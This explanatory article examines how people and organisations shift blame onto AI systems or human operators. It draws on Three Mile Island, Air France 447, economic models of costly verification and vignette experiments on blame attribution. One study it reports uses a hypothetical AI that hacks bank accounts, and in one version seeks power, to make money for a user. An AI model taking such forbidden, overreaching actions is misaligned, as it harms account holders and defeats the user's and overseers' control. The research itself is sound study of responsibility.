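# Blame-Shifting Between People and AI Systems When Responsibility Is Unclear

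## Who can be blamed when a person and a machine act together

Blame-shifting means describing a harm in a way that moves more responsibility from oneself to another party or a machine than the facts support. People have always done this to one another, but automated systems, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), give them something new to blame. These systems also make the facts harder to check, because a person and a machine may both have contributed to the same act. An operator can blame the software for his own mistake, and a company can blame the user for a fault in its software.

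In an invented case, a letting agency uses an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to return deposits to departing tenants. A tenant types her bank details into the agency's chat page. The agent prepares a payment of £1,800 but attaches the account number of a former tenant with nearly the same name. A clerk with forty payments to get through that morning presses "approve". The former tenant spends the money and moves abroad.

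Afterwards the clerk can say that the software chose the account and that the approval screen showed only a name and a sum. The agency can say that it employs the clerk to check payments, or tell the tenant that there was a computer error. The company that wrote the software can point to a contract that requires customers to verify every account number, and add that the agency had switched off the warning for similar names. Any of them can suggest that the tenant mistyped her details. Several of these statements may be true, and the tenant cannot check any of them.

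The software company in this story is the maker. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the clerk is the operator, the person who runs or supervises it when the harm occurs. The tenant is a user, a member of the public who uses a deployed system. She is also the victim, though many victims never use the system that harms them. One person can hold two roles. For example, someone who supervises the driver assistance in her own car is both its user and its operator. The remaining party is the agent, the AI system itself, which has no money. Porter, Ryan and colleagues point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can neither owe a duty nor be liable. However much people blame the agent, somebody else has to pay the £1,800, or the tenant goes without it.

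### Cause, blame and liability

The question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish between causing a harm, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. To identify causes, they suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The agent's wrong match and the clerk's click both pass this test. So does the agency's decision to switch off the warning, if the warning would have stopped the payment. The test does not rank these causes, so anyone who names one of them as *the* cause is making a choice, which bias can easily affect.

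Moral blame requires more than causation. On the same framework, a person can be blamed if he could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or the care others may expect. The clerk certainly helped cause the loss, but whether he deserves blame depends on what the screen displayed and whether he had time to look, given the forty payments. The agent fails the first condition because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

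Legal liability follows its own rules. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country such as England or the United States, a victim has to show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. But the law can also make a party pay without personal fault. An employer can be liable for wrongs its employees commit, and strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. So the agency might owe the tenant money even if its managers did nothing wrong, and the clerk might pay nothing despite deserving a good deal of blame.

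### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) gave that name to people who are blamed for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. Elish writes that a person can end up in this role "accidentally or intentionally".

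One of her two main cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and more water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the core, so operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

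Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish objects that the story left out the managers and engineers, though she does not deny that the operators erred. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Engineers had designed a control room that misled its operators.

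It is harder to say whether anyone slanted the story on purpose. Reporters relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, and both the management and the regulator hid the extent of the damage in the days after the accident. That is reason for suspicion, but it does not establish that anyone knew the emphasis on the operators was unfair. Even a presidential commission that described systemic problems wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

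Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that fell into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so far that the wings lose their lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, and Elish grants that the crew should have had the knowledge and time to do so.

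The design of the aircraft made this harder. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

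French investigators described a combination of causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots. Elish traces part of this focus on the pilots to rules, which can produce it without anyone intending to mislead. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If something goes wrong after such a handover (the moment when control passes between machine and person), then on paper no component has malfunctioned and only the pilot can be at fault.

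French courts have since reached opposite verdicts on the companies. In April 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The court thus found fault without proven cause, the reverse of the case of the clerk who causes a loss without being to blame for it. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported. Both have repeatedly denied the charges, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that the legal battle was likely to continue.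 The word "solely" seems odd given that a pilot held the nose up. Headlines had earlier blamed the crew for the crash, and within seventeen years of it a court had put all the blame on the companies.

Two famous accidents are not enough to show how often moral crumple zones form. Elish also limits her claim to how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. (In the legal counterpart, called a "liability sink", the operator absorbs the liability, often because they are the easiest party to sue.) Elish offers a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. After certain rapidly typed commands, it released a dose while signalling to the technician that it had not, so the technician delivered more. Elish notes that the accidents became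 public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already faulted the manufacturer, and that the technicians had almost no way of noticing the malfunction. She expects crumple zones mostly right after a well-publicised accident, which is also when the least evidence is available.

### The computer as scapegoat, and the responsibility gap

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the opposite pattern, in which people blame the computer and so deflect blame from themselves. She counted this among four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others were the "many hands" that contribute to any large system, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, and an industry that owns its software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four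 barriers in light of machine learning. It repeats her comparison with a shooting, in which the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing, and nobody would think of blaming it.

People are more tempted to blame a computer than a bullet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives several reasons. The computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, it does work that a person used to be responsible for, and people readily attribute intentions to it. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science students and found that 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. If people also assume that one culprit is enough, they see no need to look for others once they have blamed the computer.

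A more refined way to shift blame doesn't mention intentions. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its engineers can excuse each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. If a patient doesn't accept that, the engineers can call the miss a bug, and if the patient rejects that too, they can go back to the error rate. This obscures the fact that the error rate itself resulted from people's decisions. The same paper describes the "human user as scapegoat", where a manufacturer alleges misuse to hide an unclear interface or misleading instructions.

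Both patterns are more plausible because of a real difficulty, described in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Ordinarily the operator is responsible when a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented this. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

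The argument is much stronger for a single act of the machine than for the decision to use it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Porter and colleagues hold that, unless responsibility can disappear, it must trace back to the people and institutions around the system. In the deposit case, the maker could certainly have foreseen that two tenants would sometimes have similar names, even if it could not have foreseen this particular mix-up.

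The clerk and the maker can therefore both truthfully say that they did not control the agent's choice of account. They slant the story if they then treat their lack of control over that one choice as a lack of responsibility for the whole loss. A responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control, also differs from *unclear control*, in which outsiders cannot easily tell whether the person or the machine determined the harmful act. When control is unclear, somebody may well have had enough of it, and an investigator with enough time and money might find out who. A party with something to hide therefore benefits from presenting unclear control as a responsibility gap.

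### Lies, slanted truths and honest mistakes

Cooper and colleagues write that shifting blame away from people and companies can be "strategic or inadvertent", and that victims who do not know whom to blame sometimes blame the system.

Suppose the approval screen displayed the account number, but the clerk says it did not. He may remember the number and be lying. He may have a self-serving memory and now believe the number wasn't there. Or he may have made an honest mistake: the agency changed the screen last month and he has confused the two versions, an error that could as easily have counted against him. A more careful clerk would tell a selective truth, saying only that the software picked the account and leaving out that he could have seen which one. The agency's manager has the same options. She can deny an order she remembers giving, or quote the clerk's job description without mentioning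 the forty payments. She can also sincerely recall a training session that never took place, or misread which version of the software was running.

Any of these accounts counts as blame-shifting if it assigns the speaker less responsibility than the facts support. Calling it a lie also requires evidence of what the speaker believed, which outsiders rarely have, because a liar and someone who misremembers can say the same thing. A log may record that the clerk pressed "approve" at 10:42, but not whether he read the line above the button. His motive is weak evidence, because a clerk who fears for his job wants people to believe him whether or not his story is true.

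The machine can also mislead an honest witness. An operator at Three Mile Island could have sworn in good faith that there was plenty of water, because the tank he was watching was full. Neither pilot at the controls of Flight 447 knew what the other was doing. If they had survived, each might have given a sincere but wrong account of who was flying the aircraft.

Comparing many cases helps somewhat. Random memory errors should sometimes favour the clerk and sometimes not, so if clerks' errors nearly always favour them, chance is a poor explanation. But both lying and self-serving memory would produce that pattern, and it proves nothing about any one clerk. A forensic examination of the agency's software could show that the account number was on the screen that morning, but not that the clerk remembers seeing it.

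## When a false account of who was in control pays

A forensic examination of the letting agency's software could easily cost more than the missing £1,800. Nobody is likely to order one, so the clerk can say almost anything about the approval screen. A larger loss would make an examination more worthwhile, but it would also give a guilty party more to gain by lying. A small model helps show which effect is stronger. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, but economists have studied similar models since the 1970s, often applied to insurance.

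Suppose a harvest contractor is using a self-steering combine when it drives into a farmer's pumping station. The contractor owes the farmer $80,000 if he was steering, but the combine's maker owes the money if the machine was steering itself. The wreckage looks the same either way, and the contractor was alone in the cab.

### The operator's choice

Suppose the contractor was steering. If he admits it, he pays S, here $80,000. If he blames the machine and people believe him, he pays nothing. If an investigator catches the lie, he pays S plus a penalty F, which might be a fine or the value of the customers he loses. If the chance of being caught is p, lying costs him p × (S + F) on average, so it costs less than admitting he was steering whenever p is below S/(S + F).

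With a penalty of $20,000 this threshold is 80%, so the contractor gains by lying unless the investigator would catch at least four lies in five. With a penalty of $320,000 it is 20%. The threshold depends on the size of the penalty relative to the loss. A $20,000 fine would deter a lie about $1,800 if the chance of detection were above roughly 8%, so a fixed fine deters least when the loss is large.

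### How far to believe a complaint

The farmer hears the contractor blame the machine and has to judge how likely the claim is to be true. Let m be the share of harms that the machine caused, and r the share of at-fault operators who blame it anyway. Assume that operators always blame the machine when it caused the harm. A complaint is then true with probability m/(m + (1 − m)r).

If m is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the machine caused 30 of every 100 such accidents, and all 30 operators complain. Half of the 70 operators at fault, or 35, also blame the machine. Of the 65 complaints, 30 (46%) are true. If the machine had caused only 5 of the 100 accidents, 5 complaints would be true and 47 or 48 would be false, so fewer than one in ten would be true.

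A more reliable machine therefore makes honest complaints harder to believe, even though operators at fault lie at the same rate as before. For complaints to be as credible as they were at m = 0.3, that rate would have to drop from 50% to about 6%.

A low failure rate doesn't guarantee a low m, though, because m is the machine's share of the accidents that still happen. If self-steering also prevents most of the accidents that people used to cause, the machine could fail less often per hour and still cause a larger share of those that remain. Failures per hour are therefore the wrong figure for a maker to quote in answer to a complaint.

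### Why some people lie and some claims go unchecked

So far r has been a fixed number, but operators presumably lie less when someone is likely to check. Suppose the maker's insurer employs an investigator who can find out for certain who was steering. A check costs c, here $10,000, and exposing a false claim is worth B, here $50,000. B is lower than S because this insurer covers only part of the loss. A check pays for itself on average if the share of false claims times B is more than c. The investigator is indifferent between checking and not checking when that share is c/B, or 20%.

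If she checked every claim, no contractor at fault would lie, so each check would cost $10,000 and find nothing. She would soon stop, and every contractor at fault could then blame the machine without risk. If they all did, 70% of claims would be false, and a $10,000 check would bring in $35,000 on average, so she would start checking again.

The only stable outcome is in between. Contractors at fault lie just often enough that the investigator does equally well whether or not she checks a given claim, and she checks just often enough that they do equally well whether or not they lie. The first condition fixes the number of liars. If 20% of claims are false, the 30 true claims in every 100 accidents come with 7.5 false ones, so about 11% of the 70 operators at fault lie. The second condition fixes the share of claims she checks at S/(S + F), which is 80% with the small penalty and 20% with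 the large one. Nobody has to choose at random for this to work, as long as some contractors lie, others don't, and nobody can predict which claims she will check.

The most similar published model is about insurance. In *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems*, Schiller (2003) considers policyholders who can report a loss that never happened and an insurer that can pay or audit. His formula for the lying rate, taken from earlier work by Boyer, is m/(1 − m) × c/(B − c) in the notation used here, and it gives the same 11%.

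The penalty F does not appear in that formula. Raising it from $20,000 to $320,000 does not change how many contractors lie, because the investigator responds by checking less, which saves her a lot of money.

The cost of checking has a much larger effect on honesty, as these figures for m = 0.3 and B = $50,000 show:

| Cost of a check | False share of claims | Operators at fault who lie |
|---|---|---|
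| $5,000 | 10% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 20% | 11% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 29% |
| $30,000 | 60% | 64% |
| Over $35,000 | 70% | 100% |

If a check costs more than $35,000, it isn't worth the money even when everyone at fault lies, so the investigator never checks and everyone at fault lies. Unclear control does harm here by raising c, because a check costs more when it is harder for an outsider to establish who was in control. The higher c is, the further down the table the parties end up.

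The formula also implies that lying is less common when losses are larger, at least if B grows with the loss. Doubling B to $100,000 cuts the lying rate from 11% to about 5%, because checks become more worthwhile. If B is below about $14,000, a $10,000 check is never worth making and everyone at fault lies. For insurance, Schiller concludes that competing insurers who cannot promise to audit do best by offering to pay *more* than the loss, because the larger payout gives them a stronger reason to audit, which reduces fraud.

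Checks also change how a machine's reliability affects the credibility of honest complaints. If the machine causes only 5% of harms and the investigator adjusts, the lying rate falls to about 1.3% and 80% of claims blaming the machine are still true. An honest operator of a very reliable machine risks being disbelieved mainly when his listeners can't check his claim or still assume the old lying rate.

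### Promising to check

The investigator would do better if she could commit in advance to checking slightly more than 80% of claims (with the small penalty), which would deter every liar. The checks would cost an average of about $2,400 per accident, compared with $3,750 for lies and checks together without the commitment. But once the claims came in, she would know they were all true and that each $10,000 check would be wasted.

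Much of the theory of costly checks starts from *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which takes this promise for granted. In its basic case, one of two parties learns how much a project earned, and the other finds out only if the first pays to have the result verified. They agree beforehand on what to pay and when to verify. Townsend proves that, under some technical conditions, the best contract sets a fixed payment with no check when the project does well, and requires verification only when the informed party reports a bad result. This closely resembles a bond, where investors examine the books only if the firm declares bankruptcy.

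Part of his reasoning applies to the combine. If nobody verifies a fact, a payment cannot depend on it, because the party who knows the fact will report whichever version costs them least. So if nobody checks who was steering, a rule that excuses the contractor when the machine was steering will excuse him every time. His reasoning also explains why the investigator needs to check only claims that favour the speaker, and not confessions, unless someone else is paying the contractor to confess.

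Townsend then shows by example that checking at random can beat checking with certainty. If the punishment is severe enough, very rare checks suffice, just as S/(S + F) shrinks towards zero when F grows. However, he assumes that checks are never wrong. Suppose the investigator wrongly condemns 5% of the honest claimants she checks. With the small penalty and frequent checks, 4% of honest claimants lose $100,000. With the large penalty and rare checks, 1% lose $400,000. The average loss per honest claimant is $4,000 either way, but the large penalty with rare checks is more likely to bankrupt an innocent person.

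Schiller objects that once an insurer had received a claim, it would break its promise to audit at a certain rate whenever that was profitable. Other economists have proposed solving this with a common agency that pays part of the audit costs, or with a contract that gives an outside investigator a reason to audit at the promised rate. Schiller doubts that either works everywhere, because insurers competing on price can't easily collect the money for an agency in advance, and an insurer that has signed a contract with an investigator has reasons to renegotiate it.

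Schiller proposes targeting the checks better. If a detection system flags 80% of false claims and only 20% of honest ones, the investigator can concentrate on flagged claims, and the lying rate in the combine example falls from 11% to under 3%. A steering log could provide this kind of signal. But Schiller assumes that the policyholder cannot manipulate the signal, and a contractor or maker with access to the log might be able to.

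### Making the truth harder to find

Besides lying about who was steering, the contractor could wipe the cab's display or pay an expert to confuse the issue. Economists distinguish between making a false account more expensive to check and making it permanent.

*Hardball and the soft touch* (Bond and Crocker, 1997) studies policyholders who spend money to make their losses more expensive to verify. If a group of contractors in the combine model doubled the cost of a check to $20,000, the lying rate would rise from 11% to 29%. Bond and Crocker propose changing what policyholders gain from this evasion by overpaying losses that are easy to monitor and underpaying those that are not. A contractor whose story is easy to confirm would then get slightly more than he is owed.

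Under costly falsification, by contrast, the claimant spends resources to change the apparent facts, and an investigator will see the changed version. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) analyses insurance contracts for people who can exaggerate a real loss in this way. Most disputes over machines are probably closer to exaggeration than to outright invention, because the person and the machine often both contributed, and a contractor need only overstate the machine's part.

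If checks can't expose a falsehood, the remaining defence is to make it unprofitable. Suppose a contractor must spend 40 cents on doctored evidence for each extra dollar of loss he shifts onto the machine. He gains nothing if each of those dollars cuts his bill by only 40 cents. In the contracts in Lacker's *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, where the payment varies with the reported outcome, it likewise changes by less than a dollar for each dollar reported.

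*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) similarly concludes that liability insurers should systematically underpay at the margin, though not by so much that claimants sue. But honest claimants get the same reduced rate. A contractor whose combine really did steer itself into the pumping station would bear some of the loss because other contractors might be lying.

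### Care before the accident

False accounts can also affect how careful people are beforehand. When checks happen at the stable rate, a contractor at fault pays $80,000 on average whether he lies or confesses, so he has as much financial reason to steer carefully as if nobody could lie. If checks are too expensive, he pays nothing and has no financial reason to be careful.

A court that can't tell who was in control might divide the damages among the parties. This leads to a problem that Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed for people who work together. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the task as finding a way to pay team members who can see what the team produces but not one another's effort. Each member bears the whole burden of his own effort but shares the benefit with the others, so everyone does too little.

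The contractor and the maker are a team in this sense if outsiders see only that the accident happened. Suppose each could take a precaution that costs $3,000 and makes the accident five percentage points less likely, which saves $4,000 on average. Both precautions are worth taking, but if the two parties split the loss equally, each would spend $3,000 to save itself only $2,000, so neither takes the precaution. Each would have to bear at least 75% of the loss for its precaution to be worthwhile. No split can give both parties that much, so at least one will skip its precaution even if neither lies.

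Holmström's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme in which the payments need not balance. For example, the contractor and the maker could each owe $80,000 after an accident, one paying the farmer and the other paying the outsider. Each would then gain the full $4,000 from his own precaution. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that such schemes do not generally produce the best effort from people who dislike risk. He studies an alternative called a "massacre" contract, which keeps the money inside the team and punishes all but one member when the result is bad. Either scheme seems hard to defend to a maker whose machine worked perfectly. Double payment would also give the contractor and the maker a shared interest in hiding the accident.

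### Guilt, memory and a second liar

Everyone in the model lies whenever they benefit from it, but real people are more scrupulous. In *Is Investment in Prevention Correlated with Insurance Fraud?*, Feess, Nguyen and Noy (2025) ran an online experiment with 956 participants. Those playing policyholders could suffer a loss that another participant mostly covered. If the loss occurred, they learned they could overstate it, and they knew they risked no punishment. A purely selfish person would always overstate the loss, but only 47% did.

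In the model, if lying feels as bad to the contractor as losing $40,000, his threshold with the small penalty drops from 80% to 40%. But even if most contractors refuse to lie, the total number of lies may not fall. If 53% never lie, the investigator's break-even point is still a false share of 20%, so the others can lie about 23% of the time before she has any reason to check more. The total falls only if fewer than 11% of contractors at fault are willing to lie at all.

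Feess and colleagues also tested whether people feel entitled to overstate a loss after paying for precautions. Of the participants the computer had assigned to pay, 47% overstated their loss, compared with 41% of those it had not assigned to pay. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The model also treats each accident as the contractor's only one. In practice, a farmer can ask others about a contractor's past accidents. If machines cause 30% of harms, an honest contractor with three accidents would have reason to blame the machine for all three only about 3% of the time, whereas a habitual liar would do so every time. A contractor with a defective combine would also blame it every time, so someone should inspect the combine before suspecting the contractor. The investigator can build a reputation too. If contractors can see how often she checks, a check that finds no lie today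 may still deter lies next year, which makes her commitment to checking somewhat more credible than a promise alone.

Self-deception causes a worse problem. The threshold S/(S + F) doesn't deter a contractor who sincerely believes that the machine was steering, since he doesn't expect a check to contradict him. If 15% of contractors at fault misremember in this way, their claims alone raise the share of false claims to 26%. That is above the 20% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the investigator checks every claim. Deliberate liars then stop lying, and the only people penalized are those who honestly misremember. The investigator could avoid this only by establishing what each contractor believed, which is no easier here than it was with the clerk.

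The maker has been silent so far, but it has as much to gain from a false account as the contractor does. If the maker denies fault after every accident, its denial carries no information, and a complaint remains 46% likely to be true in the earlier example with r at 0.5. If it admits half of the accidents its machine caused, its denials become more convincing, including the false ones. A complaint that the maker disputes is then only 30% likely to be true, the same as the farmer's estimate before anyone said anything.

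Two parties can also lie together. For example, the contractor and the maker might agree to say that the farmer had moved a boundary marker. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on systems of several AI agents, reports little research on attributing responsibility among strategic parties and identifies no earlier work on whether a coalition can manufacture someone else's responsibility. Its method applies a standard test of causation to this kind of framing, to check whether the coalition's departures from expected conduct made the victim's action decisive. If they did, the method assigns each framer a degree of responsibility for the framing. This requires a certified record of what every party did, which the farmer does not have.

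## How observers divide blame between a person and a machine

In the combine example, the contractor paid nothing if people believed that the machine had been steering. Real listeners may believe him and still blame him for not taking the wheel, so how much a false account helps him depends on how people divide the blame once they accept it. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this mostly with vignettes, in which participants read a short invented story about an accident or a mistake and rate how much each party is to blame. In some experiments they blame the person more, in others they blame the machine more, and in a few the blame doesn't depend on which party is the machine.

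### The person beside the machine

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the preprint of a study that Awad and colleagues published in 2020, reports early results on cars with two drivers, one steering and the other able to intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. If the second driver needlessly took over and killed a pedestrian, participants blamed that driver more than the first. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake: the first was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to react. Participants then blamed the two about equally if both were human or both were machines, but consistently blamed the machine less if it shared the car with a person.

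People sometimes blame a human who has no controls. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) mentions earlier research in which participants held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible for crashes, in part because they expected the occupants to foresee the danger.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery described sixteen accidents to 30 Americans eligible for jury service. Each accident happened after a car's AI had instructed the human to take over. Participants rated fault from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), and the average was 12.5. Two further groups of 30 used scales that replaced the AI with its developers or with the company that built it, and their averages were 12.5 and 15.4, respectively. Another 35 people answered separate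 questions about fault, cause, blame and legal liability, and gave nearly the same answer to each.

Avery calls this tendency to fault whoever receives control "fumble bias". Some of this blame may be fair, because in some stories the driver had been driving for half an hour or more before the crash. But the average was below 28 for every story, including those where the driver had just taken over.

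Avery's experiment on bail is better evidence of a bias, because it includes a human adviser for comparison. He told 130 people about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 was more usual. The defendant could not pay and went to jail, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. They placed blame on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), and the average was 37.6 for the AI and 46.8 for the expert. The judge had the same duties in both versions, so the nine-point gap must come from the kind of adviser. Avery suggests that people find it hard to blame something they think has no moral capacity. Participants who rated a party's moral capacity higher did tend to blame that party more, though only slightly.

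*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,801 participants across them, in which people judged an office worker. Participants read that a team of two at a bank had processed loan applications and that an internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake. One member was a human employee, and the other was either an AI system or another employee. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the human they were judging). In some versions, they imagined being that human.

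| Study | People | Whom they judged | Share with a human teammate | Share with an AI teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 (both versions) | Another employee | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another employee | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 (both versions) | Themselves | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
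| 4 | | Another employee | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The human's share rose by 7 to 14 points in every version, an effect Nyilasy and colleagues call "AI-induced human responsibility". They did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. That leaves more room for chance findings, although six results in the same direction would be unlikely by chance.

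The participants still protected themselves. In the fourth study, they gave themselves 56 points but gave 64 to another employee in the same position. In the first study, those with an AI teammate still put slightly more than half the responsibility on the AI. Accepting blame for an imaginary loan also has no real consequences. In contrast, an experiment by Dong and Bocian, which Joo (2024) cites in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people held an AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

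Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy: people assume that an AI works within limits someone else has set, so the human is the one who could have decided differently. In the second study, participants rated the human as having more of the team's autonomy when the teammate was an AI (about 70 points, against 53 with a human teammate). The human's share of responsibility rose by 12 points on average, and the difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify the responsibility they had already assigned.

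### Who chose the harmful act

If perceived autonomy matters, people should blame an AI more when it visibly makes its own decisions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this with a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI hacks bank accounts to do it. Fifty participants rated the blame each deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45.

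Carro and Lagnado then told 159 people different versions of the story. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, blame for the user rose to 87 and blame for the AI fell to 47. When the user had asked only for money, the figures were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They hardly changed (49 and 73) in a third version, where the AI itself decided to seek power and then to get money for that purpose. Whether the user had ordered the hacking therefore affected blame much more than whether the AI had chosen its own goal.

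A later experiment with 160 people swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare how much people blame a human and an AI for the same act:

| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

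The human gets 20 to 40 points more in every row. The two groups compared were recruited separately and their average ages differed by about seven years, so the direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. The gap is largest when the human or AI carries out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse, but see an AI that obeys as just doing what it was told.

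In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 participants across three studies read about humans and machines acting independently of each other in driving, medicine and war. They blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and did so equally for people and machines. In the third study, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less, regardless of which was human.

The machines in these stories acted on their own, while the AI in the bank and handover experiments works under a human or passes control to one. That difference probably explains part of the disagreement between the results, but it can't explain all of it. Participants blamed an AI that chose to hack 20 points less than a human who made the same choice, even though that AI was acting on its own too.

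### Who else participants can blame

Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study could divide responsibility only between two teammates. They could not blame the bank for its training or the software company for a biased model. Most real defendants would be among the parties the study left out, and experiments that include such parties show that people assign blame differently depending on whom they can choose from.

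In Joo's first study, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and rated on a seven-point scale how much of a mind the AI had. For each extra point on that scale, the AI's share of responsibility was 3.8 percentage points larger and the company's was 3 percentage points smaller.

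That was only a correlation, so Joo next gave the AI a personality. In one version, an AI that allocated vaccines became "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a fondness for Star Wars. The 163 participants blamed Tay more than an AI without a name, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. They did not blame the company any less, but this time they rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. In a third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame, and the company's share again fell when the AI seemed human (d = 0.34). This last result is weak because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. The result would not have reached the usual threshold for significance in a two-tailed test.

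The AI therefore seems to reduce the company's blame mainly when people must divide a fixed total. Juries that divide fault into percentages face the same constraint as people answering the questionnaire. Even so, the company always received a larger share of the blame than the AI, however human the AI seemed.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) also used separate scales and found a surprising result. Legal scholars had worried that judges could deflect blame by following algorithms, and would face extra blame if they ignored one and were wrong. The study preregistered both predictions and tested them on 2,765 people, in two samples that matched the US population. In the story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more, by 9% of the scale, if an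 algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone. The increase was 6% if the judge had ignored an algorithm's advice to send the driver to prison.

These effects are small, and advice from a human probation officer had a similar effect. In a follow-up with a third sample, it made no significant difference whether the judge had used an algorithm or decided alone. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. This may be because, in the follow-up, those who thought the judge had let the algorithm replace his own judgment blamed him more.

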